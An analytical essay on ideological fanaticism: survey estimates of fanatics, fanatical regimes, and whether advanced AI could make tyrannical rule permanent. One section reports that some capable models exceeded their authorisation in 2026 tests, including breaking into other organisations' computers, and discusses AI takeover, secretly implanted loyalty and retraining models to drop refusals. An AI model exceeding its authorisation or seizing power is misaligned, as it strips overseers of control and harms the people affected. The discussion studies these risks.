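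### Christian dominion and political violence in the United States

The American number comes from a survey by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a polling organisation. *A Christian Nation?* (2023) asked more than 6,000 Americans whether they agreed with five statements, including "God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society". About 20% agreed, or roughly 50 million adults.

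This statement does not mention violence or enemies, so a pacifist who hoped that Christians would set a good example in business, schools and politics could agree with it. In PRRI's 2023 surveys, 15% mostly agreed and only 6% completely agreed (PRRI, 2025). If dogmatic certainty is part of fanaticism, the 6% who completely agreed, about 15 million people, are more likely to be fanatics than those who mostly agreed.

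PRRI also uses the five answers to sort people on a scale of Christian nationalism, from "adherents", who agree most strongly, through "sympathizers" and "skeptics" to "rejecters", who completely disagree with all five statements. The share of adherents has hardly grown, from 10% of Americans in the 2023 survey to 11% in PRRI's *Mapping Christian Nationalism Across the 50 States* (2026). PRRI separately asks whether "true American patriots" may have to resort to violence to save the country. In 2025, 30% of adherents agreed, compared with 23% of sympathizers, 14% of skeptics and 11% of rejecters, according to The Wild Hunt's *Survey Examines Christian Nationalism Across the USA* (2026).

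Multiplying these figures by the size of each group shows that adherents who accept that violence may be necessary are about 3% of the population (0.11 × 0.30), or some 8 million adults, far fewer than the 50 million. Skeptics and rejecters are much less likely to agree, but they are so numerous that they make up half of all the Americans who do.

Answers to this question also changed with the government. In a chart from PRRI (2026), 40% of adherents and 6% of rejecters agreed in 2022. By the last survey of 2025, a year after Donald Trump's re-election, 28% of adherents and 17% of rejecters agreed. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* also reports that agreement has fallen significantly among Republicans since the election and risen slightly among Democrats in the past year. People who are sure of an unchanging truth should not become much less willing to fight for it because their candidate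 won, so the question seems to measure, at least in part, how people feel about whoever is in charge.

The patriotic wording makes little difference. In December 2025, PRRI (2026) asked some respondents about "everyday Americans" instead, and 21% agreed, compared with 20% for patriots. Only 4% agreed completely. Althaus and co-authors left the patriots question out of their count of ethno-nationalists because someone might agree while thinking of a foreign invasion. That worry is reasonable, but the dominion question, which they kept, is no clearer.

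### Counting Christians and Muslims by the same standard

For Africa, Althaus and co-authors used a survey question closer to the harm they fear. For *Tolerance and Tension* (2010), Pew Research Center interviewed more than 25,000 people in 19 countries that hold three quarters of sub-Saharan Africa's population. Pew asked whether arms and violence against civilians in defence of one's religion could be justified often, sometimes, rarely or never. Althaus and co-authors estimate that about 15% of African Christians would answer "often" or "sometimes", and apply this to the 700 million Christians in Africa today.

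The rates behind that average vary widely. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 13% of Christians and 58% of Muslims gave one of those answers, according to Pew Research Center's *Interreligious Harmony and Tensions* (2010). In Tanzania, only 2% of Christians and 3% of Muslims did (Catholics & Cultures, *Pew survey on Christian attitudes and beliefs in Tanzania*). Muslims were more likely than Christians to justify such violence in seven of the twelve countries where Pew could compare them, with no significant difference in the other five. Local conflicts probably explain some of this variation, and many of them have changed since 2009.

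The main evidence on Muslims is a survey question about the death penalty for leaving Islam. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013) covers 39 countries and territories and more than 38,000 interviews. Althaus and co-authors calculate from these data that 350 million Muslims support the penalty. They raise the total to about 400 million to allow for countries that Pew left out, such as Saudi Arabia. Pew also left out India, which has one of the world's largest Muslim populations.

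Support among Muslims for executing apostates ranges from about 64% in Egypt and Pakistan to 6% in Russia and 0.5% in Kazakhstan, according to WWRN's *64 percent of Muslims in Egypt and Pakistan support the death penalty*. The article calculates these figures by multiplying the share of Muslims who want Islamic law by the share of that group who favour the penalty. This leaves out anyone who favours the penalty without wanting Islamic law in general, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

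Far fewer Muslims, about 150 million, think that suicide bombing in defence of Islam is often or sometimes justified. The question behind this figure is much closer to the one Pew asked African Christians. If support for violence is the standard for all three groups, the counts are about 8 million American Christians, 100 million African Christians and 150 million Muslims. The total is about 260 million, less than half the original estimate of 550 million for the same groups.

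It still makes sense to count people who would execute apostates, because they want a government to kill people for their beliefs, and support for a persecuting state may matter more for the long-term future than support for bombers. But the same standard should apply to everybody, so pollsters would have to ask Christians, Hindus, nationalists, communists and atheists whether the state should execute or imprison people for what they believe. Without those answers, the estimate uses different measures for different groups, so its ranking of them means little.

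As a check on their total, Althaus and co-authors cite Gallup polls implying that about 760 million adults think it is sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. Gallup's *Views of Violence* is based on interviews with about 1,000 people in each of 131 countries between 2008 and 2010. The polls' agreement with the total is weaker support than it looks, because the interviewers offered only two answers, "never justified" and "sometimes justified", and did not mention an ideology. Someone thinking of a revolt against a dictator, or of revenge for a dead relative, might choose "sometimes".

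Gallup's analysts also found that religious devotion had little to do with the answers. People in poorer and less stable countries were more likely to accept attacks by individuals. Mogahed and Younis add in *Religion Does Not Color Views About Violence* that residents of predominantly Muslim countries accepted such attacks about as often as people elsewhere. In the United States, at least seven in ten members of every major religious group rejected them, and Muslims were the most likely to do so, at 89%. The 760 million are therefore unlikely to be the same people as the religious fundamentalists who make up most of the original estimate.

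Depending on the survey question, Egyptians could be presented as among the most fanatical people in the world or among the least. Egypt has one of the highest levels of support for executing apostates, but in Gallup's polls it tied with Finland for the strongest rejection of attacks on civilians by individuals.

Gallup also asked whether it was sometimes justified for the military to target and kill civilians. Americans were the most likely to say it was, at 49%, compared with 43% of people in Haiti and Israel. Few of these Americans can have been fanatics in the sense of the triad. But armies have killed far more people than terrorists have, so their answers support the Indonesian sociologist's complaint that a search for zealots overlooks violence that people regard as normal.

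Very few people act on such opinions. Surveys around 2010 implied that some 200,000 American Muslims thought violence in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, while the authorities had charged about 40 with jihadist terrorism. Similarly, hardly any of the roughly 50 million Americans who say that patriots may have to resort to violence have attacked anyone. Passive supporters matter mainly when somebody organises them, and governments are best able to do that.

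### Governments with fanatical ideologies

In a report published in early 2026, Althaus and co-authors counted only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they had about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Iran's constitution makes its supreme leader answerable only to God, and in 2023 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, said that "Death to America" was a policy as well as a slogan. The Taliban have cut off the internet across large parts of Afghanistan to "prevent immorality". The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, would also qualify if they had a recognised state.

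A war, a revolution or a contested succession could take any of these regimes off the list, but the totals would change little. Adding China would change them much more, because it has about 17% of the world's people and an economy of $20 trillion. It is also the main American rival in AI. Althaus and co-authors call China a pragmatic technocracy that gave up Mao's fanaticism long ago, though it still enforces ideological conformity and puts Mao on its banknotes. If they have misjudged its leaders, or if a later leader returns to Maoism, fanatics would control almost a fifth of humanity.

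"Ideological fanaticism as a risk factor for the long-term future" similarly classes Russia as an autocracy with some fanatical tendencies. Russia has about 5,600 nuclear warheads, and its state media mix religion with national myths. Approval of Stalin's historical role rose from 28% of Russians in 2012 to 63% in 2023. Among democracies, the paper raises concerns about Hindu nationalism in India and about the United States, where both main political camps increasingly treat elections as a fight for survival.

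Measures of democracy have also worsened. The indices from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate each country's institutions, rose for decades, peaked in the 2000s and have since declined. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, reported in 2025 that global freedom had fallen for the nineteenth year in a row. The world is still far more democratic than it was in the early 1940s.

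These indices do not measure fanaticism, because a president with no strong ideology can lower his country's score by packing the courts to protect his business friends. The decline still matters here because it removes checks that a fanatic would otherwise have to dismantle.

### Why fanatics tend to fall behind

Fanatical regimes start at an economic disadvantage. Liberal democracies control roughly three quarters of global GDP, and the most fanatical states are poor. North Korea's annual output is about $30 billion, roughly a thousandth of America's. It probably spends a quarter of that on its armed forces and nuclear programme, which has been enough to deter an invasion but would not fund a leading AI developer.

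Fanatics also struggle to keep allies, because they regard each other as heretics or enemies. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for less than two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Democracies, by contrast, can work together even when they disagree about religion and taxes. But today's loosely allied autocracies show that governments with incompatible beliefs can cooperate against a common opponent.

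Bad judgement also does fanatics a lot of harm. The Islamic State wasted fighters on Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy said the final battle would take place there. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor united the United States, where many people had wanted to stay out of the war. Such regimes partly protect themselves by allowing clear thinking in areas where they need it, such as weapons research. This is how the Soviet Union remained a superpower despite a very inefficient economy.

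Finally, talented people tend to leave harsh regimes. Russia has lost many educated workers since 2022, and more than 70% of Chinese students who earn doctorates in science and engineering in the United States stay there, though better pay may explain much of this. The harshest regimes can stop their people from leaving, as North Korea does, but scientists kept by force may not do their best work.

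### "Jewish physics" and the German bomb

Althaus and co-authors say that Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Some Nazis did reject these theories. Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led a campaign against modern theoretical physics, and in 1937 an SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, as a "white Jew".

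But the campaign had lost most of its influence by the time the bomb mattered. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared Heisenberg in 1938, and Heisenberg became a leading figure in the wartime uranium project. He and his colleagues used quantum mechanics freely and had a head start, since Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in late 1938.

Other causes better explain Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that nobody could build one in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small, while the American one employed more than 100,000 people. German physicists also made technical mistakes, such as ruling out graphite for their reactors after measuring an impure sample. Officials with no interest in racial doctrine might have made the same decisions in a country short of materials and under attack.

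Fanaticism did most of its damage earlier, by driving scientists out. Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn for decades, fled Germany a few months before the discovery and helped to explain it from Sweden. In 1940 two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, showed the British government that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was possible. Many more refugees worked on the American project. The German case is good evidence that persecution drives talented people out of a country, but much weaker evidence that fanatics cannot use science that offends them. A fanatical government that needed advanced AI might tolerate ideas it disliked, as Himmler did.

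### How fanatics come to power

Fanatics have some advantages in a struggle for power. They will take risks and make sacrifices that others avoid, and their followers are loyal. They will also use methods that their opponents rule out. Iran sent child soldiers into human-wave attacks, and the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme. Their threats are easier to believe, since a leader who seems to welcome martyrdom may really start a war. But cruelty does not always help them. Althaus and co-authors think Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan gained no large advantage from their lethal experiments on prisoners.

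Althaus and co-authors argue that fanatics are unusually good at seizing power by force, and note that most fanatics who ruled a country took power through a coup or revolution. Lenin and Mao did, as did the clerics who took over Iran in 1979. Hitler attempted a coup in 1923, and after it failed he reluctantly decided that his party would have to enter parliament.

Like a list of atrocities, these examples leave out the failures. German communists attempted uprisings in 1919, 1921 and 1923, all of which failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that hoped to overthrow the government, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 but never came close to taking power. Meanwhile, army officers with no utopian vision have carried out many successful coups. The record shows that fanatics who gain power usually do so by force, but not that they succeed more often than other people who try.

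Lenin also had the advantage of facing a state in crisis, and Iran's clerics had help from liberals, Marxists and merchants in bringing down the Shah. Ayatollah Khomeini's followers then pushed these allies aside. This suggests that intolerance is less of a handicap than it seems, since fanatics can work with people they despise until they have won.

New ideologies can also spread quickly. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust, and communist governments at their peak ruled over a third of humanity. If AI put millions of people out of work or destroyed their trust in what they read, a movement nobody has heard of yet could grow just as fast. AI systems might speed this up by flattering users or tailoring an extreme creed to each of them, but they might equally help people find the errors in that creed.

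### Who leads in AI and how the lead could change hands

In late 2026, American companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, still lead in AI. China is the only other country with a realistic chance of catching up soon. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that China was about two years behind in mid-2024 and adds that the gap seems to have narrowed. Althaus and co-authors think it almost impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up by their own efforts.

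Such a regime could try to steal an AI model that it cannot build. A trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that a thief could copy like any other file. Spies similarly helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. The Soviets still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model needs only enough computer chips to run it.

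A lack of chips would still limit a country like North Korea, which could run a few copies of a stolen model but perhaps not the millions needed to replace soldiers and officials. A stolen model would also soon be outdated unless the thief could improve it or steal the next one. Theft is therefore most dangerous close to the point where a model can do AI research by itself, because a thief might then catch up without many experts.

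Fanatics could also gain the lead in AI by taking power in the country that already has it. In the United States, they could do this by winning an election and then dismantling the checks on the presidency, or by using AI to carry out a coup. Control of a leading AI company might be enough, and Althaus and co-authors remark that people of erratic judgement or questionable character already lead some of these companies.

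They also argue that fanatics' prospects get worse the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, since bad reasoning and narrow coalitions do more damage over time. But a longer wait also gives fanatics more chances to take over the leading country. The chance that they are in power at some distant date is roughly

average length of fanatical rule ÷ (average length of fanatical rule + average time between takeovers)

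where the second period runs from the end of one fanatical government to the start of the next. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country goes 100 years on average before fanatics take over, and that they then rule for 12 years, as Hitler did. The chance is 12 ÷ 112, or about 11%. If they rule for 70 years, about as long as the Soviet Communist Party, it is 41%. For a country that is free of fanatical rule today, the chance five years from now would be only 4% or 5% in either case. Waiting therefore helps only if fanatics' disadvantages make takeovers much rarer or bring fanatical governments down much sooner.

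A takeover by fanatics in the United States would be worse than a theft of AI models, because the new rulers would also get the data centres and the companies. Many of the engineers might leave, as many physicists left Germany after 1933. The physicists' departure badly hurt Germany because they took their knowledge with them. Engineers who fled the United States would leave the model weights behind, and if the models could already do most of the engineers' work, losing them might do the government little harm.

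## Whether AI could make fanatical rule permanent

### How fanatical regimes have ended

Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and ended when enemy armies had overrun most of it. German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, but he survived. Most of the army kept obeying him until he shot himself the following April, with Soviet soldiers a few streets away. The Khmer Rouge lasted less than four years. After they raided Vietnamese villages and massacred the inhabitants, Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the Cambodian capital in two weeks. Purges had already driven some Khmer Rouge officers across the border, and the Vietnamese chose one of them, Heng Samrin, to lead the new government.

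Stalin and Mao died in office, and their deaths changed both countries a great deal. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and three years later Nikita Khrushchev denounced him in a speech to party delegates. Less than a month after Mao died in 1976, his successor arrested four of his most radical allies, including his widow. By the early 1980s Chinese peasants were farming for themselves again. The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries, so fanatical rule can fade while the regime survives.

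Belief also faded, and by the 1980s many Soviet officials had joined the Party to advance their careers. Mikhail Gorbachev, whose grandfathers had both been imprisoned under Stalin, loosened censorship and tried to revive the failing economy, but it got worse. In August 1991 hardliners attempted a coup, which collapsed in three days after commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament. The Soviet Union broke up four months later.

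*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that peaceful mass movements have brought down many governments, but never the most totalitarian and fanatical ones. Ordinary dictatorships also end in other ways. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, a 2014 paper by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, presents data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as over when the rules about who can belong to the ruling group change, so Iran's revolution ended one autocracy and began another. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so less than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

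About a third of autocracies end with a coup and a quarter with an election, according to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of a later book by the same three scholars. Milan Svolik, another political scientist, counted dictators instead of regimes and found that insiders removed about two thirds of the 303 who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings removed about one in ten.

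A typical dictator has most to fear from the people around him. Stalin and Mao feared these people and purged them repeatedly, which may be partly why they lasted until old age. But purges could not stop them from dying, and Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands. To make fanatical rule permanent, AI would have to deal with the ruler's death and invasion as well as coups.

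### How AI might remove these dangers

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a detailed case that AI could do this in their report "AGI and Lock-In". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. William MacAskill takes up their argument in an essay for a research organisation, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It could proceed as follows:

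1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It lets this AGI govern, or it builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution and to follow the AGI's ruling in cases of doubt.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that newer systems, which change as they learn, still have the goals they started with.

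MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. The procedure would work just as well for a bad constitution, a holy book or a party programme, and the machines enforcing it would have no reason to hesitate as the Soviet commandos did.

Copying protects an AI's values in the same way it protects other data. Suppose that each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check, and that the system always restores the majority version. It can fail only if at least two copies are corrupted, which has a probability of about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). With five copies, the probability falls to about 0.001%. Human institutions have no comparable safeguard. A party that wants its doctrine to survive has to teach it to children,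 who may not accept it.

AI would also make it much cheaper to watch people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. They knew a great deal about the protest movement, but when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces held back. Better information would not have saved the government unless somebody had been willing to act on it. AI could read every message, track people by their faces, and carry out the orders that East German policemen might have refused.

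A ruler who never died would avoid the succession crisis that follows a dictator's death. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing would also prevent a succession crisis, unless the ruler was assassinated.

Belief might not fade between generations either. Most minds in such a future would probably be AIs, and their makers could choose what the AIs wanted. Governments might one day be able to choose what children want, too. MacAskill concludes that a permanent dictatorship would not need to be totalitarian, because there is no point in spying on citizens who are incapable of wanting to rebel. In Toby Ord's terms, such a society would be a desired dystopia from its first generation.

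Foreign enemies could still overthrow a fanatical regime unless it ruled the whole world. A regime that ruled only part of it could survive if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers eventually found new weapons or tactics. But if scientists had already discovered everything useful, no new weapon would upset the balance. Rival states could also sign treaties that AGIs enforced in both countries, provided each side could inspect the other's AGIs well enough to verify their goals. Both might want such a treaty to avoid the losses of a war, even if one of them was fanatical.

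The case that AI would protect a fanatical regime from economic failure and bad decisions is weaker. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast events so well that rulers would seldom lose power by mistake. But a ruler who punished bad news, as Mao's government did during the Great Leap Forward, might also retrain an AI that gave him unwelcome forecasts. He would benefit from good advice only if he tolerated it, at least in private.

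This technology might arrive quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technical progress into a decade. At that pace, Hitler's twelve years in power would have brought 120 years of progress, perhaps including the technology he needed to stay in power. People and institutions would not speed up to match. If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Foreign governments might have similarly little time to decide whether to stop a tyrant from entrenching himself. On the other hand, a decade of such upheaval could threaten a ruler's hold on power more than any earlier period has.

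### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance h of ending each year, its chance of surviving for n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The table below compares four invented risks, two that stay constant and two that fall over time.

| Chance of ending each year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |
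| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 2%, halving every decade | 82% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2%, halving every decade but never below 0.01% | 82% | 67% | 61% | 25% | 0 |

A regime will eventually end if it faces a constant risk of collapse that nobody can remove, even one as small as 1 in 10,000 a year. If the risk shrinks quickly enough, however, the regime could last forever. For example, if the yearly risks add up to about 20 percentage points in the first decade and the risk halves every decade after that, the total never exceeds 40 points. The regime's chance of surviving forever is then roughly e^(−0.4), or 67%, and it faces nearly all of its danger in the first few decades.

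Historical data are little help in choosing the right row. The 280 regimes in the data from Geddes and colleagues account for 4,587 country-years. If all of them had ended, the average risk would have been about 6% a year (280 ÷ 4,587). Many were still in power in 2010, so the true figure is lower. Old regimes could appear safer than young ones even if no ruler ever became more secure, because fragile regimes fall early. Suppose half of all regimes have a 10% risk each year and half have a 1% risk. The average is 5.5% at the start but 2.2% among those that survive for 20 years, although no regime's risk has changed. The long survival of North Korea is therefore weak evidence that a regime can keep reducing its own risk.

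MacAskill expects the risk to fall because a government that is secure in the short term can use that time to become secure in the long term. A world government that was safe for ten years could use them to make itself safe for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to prepare for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, as long as the government is secure enough to keep developing it.

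Doubling the length of each period would not by itself give the regime a real chance of lasting for ever. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving the first ten, which add up to 10,230 years. That is a very long time for a tyranny, but its chance of survival would still shrink towards zero as more periods passed. To have a real chance of permanence, its risk of falling would also have to decrease by a large enough margin from each period to the next.

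Stephen Clare estimates the chance of permanent totalitarian rule over the whole world at about 1 in 30,000. He multiplied a 10% chance that somebody builds an AI that gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that the first state to build it is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state could then make its rule permanent. The estimate depends heavily on the last figure, and raising it to 50% would make the result about 1 in 670. MacAskill finds permanence much more plausible than Clare does. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. But his figure covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it is not an estimate of the risk of tyranny.

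### Whether a ruler could trust his AI

An AI that replaces soldiers and officials protects a ruler only if it obeys him. In 2026 leading developers disclosed that some of their most capable models had exceeded their authorisation, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. An AI can do this without plotting against its owner, for instance by pursuing a task in a way that nobody approved. Even so, one such mistake could be fatal to a dictator who had put the AI in charge of his army.

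But he would be comparing the machines with his generals, and Svolik's figures suggest that generals are not very trustworthy either. He could also keep human officers for as long as the machines needed testing. The developers' trouble in 2026 shows that reliable obedience is hard to achieve with present methods, but it may become easier, since intent alignment researchers are working on it.

A more lasting problem is that copies of an AI share its flaws. When a few German officers turned against Hitler, most of their colleagues stayed loyal, partly because they were different people with different opinions. A million copies of one AI might all turn against the ruler at once if they met a situation that its trainers had not foreseen. Comparing the copies with the original would not reveal a flaw that the original also had. An engineer could also secretly make the AI loyal to himself, and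 the checks would then preserve that loyalty. The ruler could reduce the danger by having several independently built systems watch one another, but more engineers would then be in a position to betray him.

An AI from a decent company might refuse to help a tyrant, which could slow him down if he only rented access to it. But anyone who holds a model's weights can usually retrain it to drop its refusals. If an AI did turn on a fanatic, his subjects would not necessarily be freed, because the AI might keep power for some purpose of its own. Unreliable AI therefore reduces the risk of permanent fanatical rule partly by increasing the risk of an AI takeover.

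### Drift, quarrels and interpretation

MacAskill's example of a government full of copies of Stalin would be stable only if the copies wanted the original to rule, in which case they would no longer be exact copies. Stalin trusted almost nobody, and each copy would know exactly what the others were capable of. If every copy wanted to rule, each would have a reason to get rid of the rest. AIs committed to a doctrine would avoid this problem, because any number of them can want everyone to obey the same doctrine.

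The ruler himself might change over thousands of years, through reflection or because he grew tired of his cause. MacAskill responds that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could choose to be so certain of his faith that no evidence would shake him, and a party member could make his loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it was. Someone who wanted both to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire would resist any later attempt to undo the change. Such editing is easiest to imagine for minds that run on computers. For a biological ruler, it would require a much better understanding of the brain than anyone has now.

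People have to interpret doctrines, and their interpretations can diverge or change. Early Muslims split over who should succeed Muhammad, and the division between Sunnis and Shias has lasted for well over a thousand years. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping brought back markets under the name of "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which allowed the Party to abandon much of Mao's programme without renouncing him. New technology would raise questions that existing scriptures do not cover, such as whether an uploaded mind has a soul, or whether someone who has been copied commits one sin or two. An official who wanted to soften the regime could do a great deal through his answers.

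MacAskill's procedure would put such questions to the original AGI. This would stop a later official from quietly changing the doctrine, but the AGI would still have to make a new decision in each case, and its answer might depend on how the problem was described. Two copies given the same facts in a different order might disagree, which could start a schism.

Interpretation need not make a regime milder, though. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp reduction in uncertainty about how things will turn out, which allows for considerable change within a narrow range. A theocracy's rulers might argue for centuries about who counts as a heretic without ever doubting that heretics should suffer. The regime would still be locked in under this definition, although the outcome of the argument would matter enormously to the people concerned.

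### Whether rivals would step in

Cambodia shows that outsiders can end a fanatical regime, but also that they can't be relied on to do so. Vietnam invaded and overthrew the Khmer Rouge mainly to protect itself. Many governments condemned the invasion, and the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years. They had support from China and the United States, which both saw Vietnam as a Soviet ally.

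Althaus and co-authors give several reasons why other powers might leave a fanatical regime alone even if it did terrible things. They might lose too much by attacking, especially if defence had become much easier than attack. Many people also believe that countries should not interfere in each other's affairs, a norm that usually does good but also protects cruel governments. Others might be afraid of seeming colonialist or intolerant, particularly if the regime's ideology had close links to a religion or culture. And if the victims were digital minds, outsiders might not be sure that they could suffer.

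To survive for a thousand years, a fanatical regime would also need its neighbours to stay out every year, because a single determined coalition could overthrow it. This is a good argument against permanence in a world like the present one, where the balance of power keeps shifting. It is much weaker if defence is so strong that even a determined coalition would fail, or if the neighbours have signed a treaty that their own AGIs prevent them from breaking.

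Fanatics might also fall behind because of their dogma. Forcing their AI to accept false beliefs could make it less useful, and rivals whose AI was designed only to find the truth would then grow faster. But Althaus and co-authors suggest that such an AI might learn to do what many scientists did under Stalin, repeating the official doctrine to the regime while reasoning honestly about practical matters. Falling behind is also less dangerous for a regime that nobody can conquer. If there were a limit to what science could discover, even a slow regime might eventually reach it and catch up. Dogma would therefore do a regime the most harm early on, when the lead in AI can still change and a regime that falls behind can still be defeated.

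### A permanent share of a divided world

Fanatics could rule forever without ruling everyone. Althaus and co-authors think it more plausible that they would control a small part of a world divided among several powers. The world has nearly always been divided this way. Even in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival, it did not control North Korea or Iran. If AI progress is gradual enough, perhaps none of the leading American and Chinese developers will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. But MacAskill considers it more likely that one country or alliance will become far stronger than all others, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

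Althaus and co-authors cite a forecast from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, that gives a 74% probability that transformative AI will be multipolar. This means that several powers will exist when the technology arrives and none will dominate. The forecast does not cover whether any of them will be fanatical or whether the division will last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that at least one of these powers is or becomes fanatical, and a 20% chance that it then keeps its territory indefinitely. The combined probability is 0.74 × 0.10 × 0.20, or about 1.5%, which is in line with Althaus's tentative guess of more than 1%. But halving either invented figure would halve the result, whereas raising the forecast from 74% to 100% would add only half a percentage point.

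A fanatical power's share of the stars could depend on decisions that have nothing to do with ideology. MacAskill argues that settlers could probably defend star systems very easily, so whoever got them first might keep them for good. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so the rush could begin soon after AI transformed the economy. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan would together get about 2% of the stars if governments divided them by population, and perhaps 0.5%, their share of world economic output, if governments auctioned them. They might get nothing if every system went to whoever arrived first. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even 0.5% would be at least 500 million.

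A division like this would have some advantages over a single world government. People outside the fanatical part could live well, and the refuge or trade they offered might give its rulers a reason to behave better. Information could also cross the border, as it did when many East Germans watched West German television. But such contact would do little for people whose rulers had designed them to want no other life. The powers would also face a constant risk of war.

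### Whether any ruler could do the same

None of these methods works only for fanatics. A corrupt ruler who wanted to enjoy his wealth forever could use loyal machines, spare copies and life-extending medicine as effectively as a fanatic could. MacAskill points out that longer lives would give selfish rulers a stronger motive to hold on to power, because they would enjoy it for longer. Decent people might also try to make their values permanent out of fear. A liberal might want to lock in liberal values to keep fascists out of power, just as a fascist would want to keep out liberals and communists. And if moral progress depends on young people seeing things differently from their elders, as Max Planck thought scientific progress did, any society that could choose its children's values might end moral progress unintentionally.

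Fanaticism still makes a ruler somewhat more likely to use these methods. Military officers who seize power often negotiate a return to the barracks when the economy fails or mass protests break out, because they still have careers there. A ruler who mainly wants money may accept safe exile if he can keep it. A ruler who thinks that giving up power would hand the world over to evil has much less reason to accept either arrangement, and more reason to plan for the time after his death. AI may also suit his goals better than those of a greedy ruler, because it can continue enforcing a doctrine after everyone who wrote it is dead.

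Fanatics quarrel over doctrine and purge their own experts, so a cautious autocrat with no ideology might manage the transition to AI rule more competently. If so, the most durable tyranny might not be a fanatical one. Fanatical rule would then be worse mainly because of what the fanatic did with his power, and because he would be less likely to leave anyone a way to end his rule.

Rulers can make some principles permanent without being fanatics. The West German constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters included that clause because they had just lived under Hitler. An AGI that enforced it would also lock in values. But the clause covers only a few principles and leaves Germans free to change nearly everything else, including their government, while a fanatic would want to permanently settle every question that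 his doctrine answers.

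## Whether fanatical values would survive reflection

A fanatic's permanent rule would be much less frightening if his values improved over time. Some people expect that they would, because fanatical values often rest on factual mistakes. Hong Xiuquan's followers killed Manchus because they believed they were fighting demons, and Stalin's police shot stamp collectors because they took them for spies. A ruler with advanced AI could use it to correct such mistakes, and he might have centuries to reflect.

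### The hopeful argument

Preference idealization means replacing what someone wants now with what they would want with more knowledge and reflection. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. In his proposal, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people they wished they were". It would then act on the wishes these improved versions of people shared.

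According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Yudkowsky applied this idea to fanatics by imagining a terrorist group skilled enough to build a superintelligent AI that did what they intended. He suggested that such people would need enough humility to see that they should not just give it a list of commandments. They might instead base it on everyone's idealized values, and idealizing those values could remove the worst parts of their own ideology.

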